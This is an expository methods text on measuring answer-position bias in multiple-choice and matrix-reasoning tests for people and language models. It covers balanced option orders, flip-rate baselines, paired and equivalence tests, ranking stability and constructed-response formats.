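### A test with the key always first

GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Its data file lists the correct answer first. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, kept that order when they gave 146 of the questions to people recruited online, so the correct answer was always Option 1. People chose Option 1 in 38.2 per cent of 513 answers, compared with 20.9 per cent of 1,618 answers on other multiple-choice tests, where the order was random. The difference was statistically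 significant (z = 7.89), and Xu and colleagues interpreted it as a position bias, but one too weak to dominate the answers.

On a test like this, however, choosing Option 1 is the same as being right. The 38.2 per cent is simply people's accuracy, and the paper's own accuracy table, which covers a subset of the questions, gives almost the same figure (38.3 per cent). At least three kinds of people would produce it:

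| Share solved (k) | Share of guesses on Option 1 (g) | Answers on Option 1 | Position preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | 25% | 38.2% | none |
| 0% | 38.2% | 38.2% | towards Option 1 |
| 21.9% | 20.9% | 38.2% | away from Option 1 |

The comparison can't separate these, so it can't isolate a position bias. The 20.9 per cent is not a reliable baseline either. Xu and colleagues used questions with 2 to 11 options, so random guessing would not necessarily put a quarter of answers on Option 1.

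The study could have avoided the problem by putting the correct answer in each of the four positions on a quarter of the questions. It could then have compared people's accuracy when the correct answer was first with their accuracy when it wasn't, or counted how often wrong answers were Option 1. The flaw probably matters little for the study's main question, whether people and AI do better together than AI alone, because only 88 of the 952 questions in the final analysis came from GPQA.

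### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment on matrix items should vary the four features of position separately. The table shows one way to do this, starting from eight options in two rows of four below the matrix.

| Feature | Versions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order | eight orders that put each figure in each place once | labels of the places, placement, layout |
| Label | numbered 1 to 8 from first to last, or from last to first | the place of every figure |
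| Placement | below, to the right of, above or to the left of the matrix | order, labels, two rows of four |
| Layout | two rows of four, or one row of eight | order, labels, side of the matrix |

Testing a model on 60 items with eight rotations and four placements takes 60 × 8 × 4 = 1,920 responses. Adding both numberings and both layouts raises the total to 7,680, which is still manageable. Testing all 40,320 possible orders of the options is impractical, because it would take more than 2.4 million responses for a single placement.

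Rotations also keep most neighbours together. As Ok and colleagues point out, the flip rate over rotations is only a lower bound on the flip rate over all orders. A better set also has eight orders, starting with 1-2-8-3-7-4-6-5. Each later order adds one to every number in the previous order, with 8 becoming 1, so the second is 2-3-1-4-8-5-7-6. Each figure then appears once in every place and comes directly after every other figure exactly once. Medical researchers use this arrangement, called a Williams square, when each patient receives several treatments in turn.

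The four placements make it possible to separate explanations that Miller and Raven's arrangements could not. If the block of options is sized and aligned as in the invented item, the place nearest the blank is number 4 when the block is below the matrix, number 5 when it is on the right, and number 8 when it is above or on the left. A preference for options near the blank should shift with the nearest place. A preference for the first place should stay at the upper left, and a preference for a particular number should move only when the numbering is reversed. Testing both layouts on every side would also separate the effects of placement and layout, which the 1939 comparison changed together.

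Researchers could use the free software described by Epifania and colleagues to create new items. It produces all four types of distractor and can print every cell and option as a separate image, which researchers can arrange on the page. They could then test whether placement near the blank increases choices of a repetition distractor more than choices of an implausible figure.

The items need to be hard enough that solvers fail many of them, or a position bias may not show. Epifania and colleagues say that difficulty seems to depend more on the type and direction of the rules, and on the number of layers of figures, than on whether the matrix is 2 × 2 or 3 × 3. They expect logical rules, such as keeping only the shapes that two cells have in common, to be harder than changes of size or shading. But they can't predict how hard a given combination will be, so the items would need a pilot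 test.

Researchers should also run the items once with only the answer options shown, because moving the options doesn't remove clues in their content. In *ReSTI* (2026), choosing the middle-sized angle among the options correctly answered 179 of 185 video questions without the video.

People remember items, so each person can see only one version of each. The eight orders and four placements make 32 versions of every item. The researcher can spread these over 32 booklets so that everyone answers 15 of the 60 items in each placement. About 105 people would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two placements on items of medium difficulty. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 650 people. These figures are rough because the calculation treats all answers as independent.

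### How much would change anyway?

The experiment also needs repeat runs of the unchanged item to measure a model's random variation. If a model gives its usual answer to an item 98 per cent of the time, two runs will differ on about 4 per cent of such items, but eight runs will include at least one different answer on about 15 per cent. A flip rate over eight orders therefore needs a baseline of eight unchanged runs, which adds 480 responses for 60 items in one placement. If 25 per cent of items flip when the order changes and 15 per cent flip when nothing does, reordering accounts for only about ten percentage points.

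Greedy decoding, which makes a model choose its most probable answer every time, reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) used it in *On the Limits of Scale* and still got different results when they repeated identical questions on another computer cluster.

### Which figures to report

The table compares four imaginary solvers on eight-option items in eight balanced orders. Each would solve 60 per cent of the items if it had no bias.

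| What the solver does on the other items | Accuracy | Flip rate, reordered | Flip rate, unchanged | Accuracy, key first | Accuracy, key elsewhere | Right in all eight orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks the first option | 65% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| picks at random | 65% | 40% | 40% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| always picks the same wrong figure | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| picks the first option, also on a tenth of the items it could solve | 59.8% | 46% | 0% | 100% | 54% | 54% |

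The solver that picks the first option and the one that picks at random have the same flip rate, but their results on the unchanged runs and their accuracy by key position differ. A flip rate of zero does not prove ability, as the third solver shows.

Accuracy by key position is the share of correct answers when the key is in a given place. If every item appears with its key in every place, differences between the places can't come from some items being harder than others. Ok and colleagues show how this measure relates to the flip rate:

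Aⱼ = S + F × hⱼ

Here Aⱼ is the accuracy when the key is in place j, S is the share of items the solver gets right in every order, F is the flip rate, and hⱼ is the accuracy on the flipping items when their key is in place j. For the solver that picks the first option, S is 0.6, F is 0.4, and h is 1 for the first place and 0 for the others, so its accuracy is 100 per cent when the key is first and 60 per cent otherwise, as in the table. A small spread in accuracy across places can therefore mean either that few answers flip or that many flip without favouring any place.

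A model's accuracy can vary little with the position of the correct answer even when the model often changes its answers after the options are reordered. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 54.7 per cent of general-knowledge questions when it answered directly and on 53.3 per cent when told to reason first, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across correct-answer positions fell from 5.6 points to 0.8. Reporting only the standard deviation would make it look as if reasoning had almost removed the model's sensitivity to order.

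The choice of measure also affects which remedy looks better. Ok and colleagues compared two methods: correcting for a model's preference for certain letters, and combining its answers to the options in their given order and in reverse. Both roughly halved the range of accuracy across positions of the correct answer. But the correction removed almost none of the flips, while combining answers removed about a third, partly by making the model choose the same wrong option each time.

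Accuracy by position of the correct answer can be misleading if each question appears in only one order. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, GPT-4.1 mini scored each option without seeing the others, so position could not have influenced it. Its accuracy still varied with the position of the correct answer. Options such as "all of the above" make no sense in isolation. Such an option was the correct answer to 41 questions, and in 37 of them it was at D. Without those questions, accuracy on questions with the correct answer at D rose from 77.4 to 82.6 per cent.

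Some benchmarks count a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a test of Polish language and images, calls this circular evaluation. *PEARL* (2026), a test about videos, has a similar rule but swaps the correct answer with one other option at a time and leaves the rest in place. Circular evaluation removes almost all lucky guesses, and in the table it recovers the 60 per cent that the first three solvers really solved.

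Counting an item as correct only if the model answers every reordered version correctly also lowers scores for random slips. A model with a 95 per cent chance of answering each version correctly will get all four versions of a four-option item right 81 per cent of the time, but all eight versions of an eight-option item right only 66 per cent of the time. Equally reliable models will therefore score lower on eight-option items. *PEARL* avoids this by adding empty options to shorter questions so that every question has four versions. The rule is also unsuitable for comparing people with models, because people can't take the same item eight times.

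### Is a difference real, and is it small enough to ignore?

Because the same items appear in both arrangements, the test should be paired. McNemar's exact test uses only the items whose results differ between the arrangements and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Suppose a model answers 40 of 60 items correctly with the options below the matrix and 32 correctly with the options to its right, with ten items changing from correct to incorrect and two changing the other way. If position had no effect, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 4 per cent. A test that treated the two scores as coming from different items would give about 14 per cent and miss the effect.

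McNemar's test detects only a net gain or loss in score. When a rotation changes 40 per cent of a solver's answers but leaves its score at 65 per cent, the test detects no effect. To test for changed answers, the researcher can use the test to compare how often answers changed when the options were reordered with how often they changed when the same items were repeated unchanged.

The 1,920 responses also come from only 60 items, and responses to the same item tend to be similar. Treating every response as independent would make the margins of error too narrow, so *A, B, C, or Stable?* calculates them by drawing random samples of items 10,000 times, keeping all the responses to each item together.

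Comparing every place in every placement produces many tests, and some will be significant by chance. With 32 tests at the usual 5 per cent level, one or two false positives are likely. *A, B, C, or Stable?* uses Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Correction can remove most of the significant results. Saxena and colleagues listed 375 cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family on some type of question. Of these, 133 were significant before correction, but only 16 were after a correction other than Holm's for all 10,434 comparisons they could have made.

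A non-significant result doesn't show that position has no effect, since the test may have been too small to find one. An equivalence test asks the opposite question. The researcher chooses in advance a difference too small to matter, such as two percentage points, and accepts equivalence only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. (The usual version is known as TOST, for "two one-sided tests".)

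Ku applied an equivalence margin of two points to the shuffled law-school questions. The official 77-question test was too short to establish equivalence, but the 1,037-question set was long enough for some models. The interval for GPT-5 is roughly −0.5 to +0.3 points, well inside the margin. The interval for the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 is about −2.0 to +3.6, so that model's nearly unchanged score doesn't establish equivalence.

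The 60-item design is suitable for finding an effect as strong as the one Miller and Raven described, but it has too few items to rule out small effects. In a single comparison between two arrangements, if the result changes on even one item, the confidence interval extends more than two percentage points on either side of the estimate. Averaging over eight orders helps, but the effect of placement may still differ between items. If that effect had a standard deviation of ten points across items, a researcher would need about 215 items to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the average effect was within two points of zero.

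### Does a ranking survive reordering?

Many users of a test care less about a model's exact score than about which of two models is better. Option order can change that ranking only if it affects one model more than the other. Saxena and colleagues tested whether it did in six of their strongest cases, all from the visual benchmark BLINK. In one BLINK task, a jigsaw, the model picks the missing part of a picture from two options. They reversed the options, or rotated them where there were four, and gave both models in each pair the same new order. They also repeated the original order.

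The smaller model stayed ahead in all 11 reordered runs and all six repeats, but the size of its lead changed. On the 150 jigsaws, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL led the 32-billion one by 30 questions in the repeat of the original order and by 9 with the options reversed. Repeats alone shifted the leads by up to 11 questions from their original values, so random variation is unlikely to explain all of that 21-question drop. Most of the other changes were no larger than those the repeats produced.

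This is good evidence that option order did not produce the six strongest cases. It is much weaker evidence about the others, because these six were among the ten largest leads. In 183 of the 375 cases, the lead was only five to seven questions, which might disappear if the test were repeated. A fairer check would reorder the options in a random sample of cases, or in all of them.

### Comparing people with models

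A comparison between people and a model should show both the same pages, with the same mix of orders, placements and layouts. If only one of them sees the options as separate images, which have no placement on a page, a difference in their choices could come from the format. Both should also answer in the same way, because a model that has to write a number can write the wrong one for the figure it chose, an error that a person who clicks on the figure can't make.

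People and models should also get the same number of attempts. Xu and colleagues took the majority vote of 20 responses as the AI's answer to each question. Taking the majority vote of up to three people raised human accuracy from 43.5 to 49.9 per cent, a bigger gain than most position effects in human exams. A person's single answer is therefore best compared with a model's single answer, not with its combined answer over eight orders of the answer options.

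Memory and practice are harder to equalise between people and models. People carry what they learn from one matrix to the next, whereas researchers often give a model each item in a new conversation. Giving the model the whole test in one conversation would be closer to what people experience, but its earlier answers might influence which positions it chooses later. Running both versions would show whether this matters.

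Attention checks unrelated to position are a safer basis for excluding participants than the positions they choose. Kunda and colleagues left out a man who mostly chose option 1. This was sensible for a study of error types, but in a study of position effects the same rule would remove the people who show the strongest effect.

### Having the solver build the answer

A test can also remove the options and have the solver construct the missing figure. *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* (Koch, Spinath and colleagues, 2022) offers 220 free items of this kind. Each matrix has 20 elements below it, and people click on those that belong in the blank cell. There are no complete figures to eliminate, and a random selection has about a one in a million chance of being right (2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations). In the formula, g is practically zero and accuracy equals k.

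This format has drawbacks. More than 2,500 applicants to German medical schools took an average of 26 minutes to complete 28 items, so 60 would take nearly an hour. They solved 16.8 of the 28 on average. The blank cell stayed empty while they clicked, so they had to remember the figure they were building. Koch and colleagues expect that showing the figure would reduce the load on working memory and improve scores, which implies that the present version measures memory as well as reasoning. They also had no evidence yet on how the scores relate to other tests or to later achievement.

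The layout of the elements may still affect answers, and order and labels can again influence a model that answers with the elements' numbers. A researcher would have to shuffle the elements to check for an effect. In this format, a preference for one position could make an answer wrong but would hardly ever produce a correct one.

A language model can instead write its own answer, which a second step matches to one of the options. The result depends heavily on how the matching is done. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, matching by text similarity reduced the flip rate to zero but sharply lowered accuracy, because the free answers often used different words from the options. When a language model did the matching, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy hardly changed and its flip rate fell from about 20 to 13 per cent. The flip rate didn't reach zero because the matching model still had to read the options in some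 order. With the same method, Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly six points of accuracy and flipped as often as before. Descriptions of figures may be harder to match than verbal answers, because "a black triangle" fits three of the options in the invented item.

Having a model score each option separately avoids this problem but creates ties. In the same experiments, a tie-breaking rule based on the content of the options, not their order, decided whether the answer was correct on 4.9 per cent of the general-knowledge questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 21.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. A report on such a test should state its tie-breaking rule and how often the rule decided the answer.
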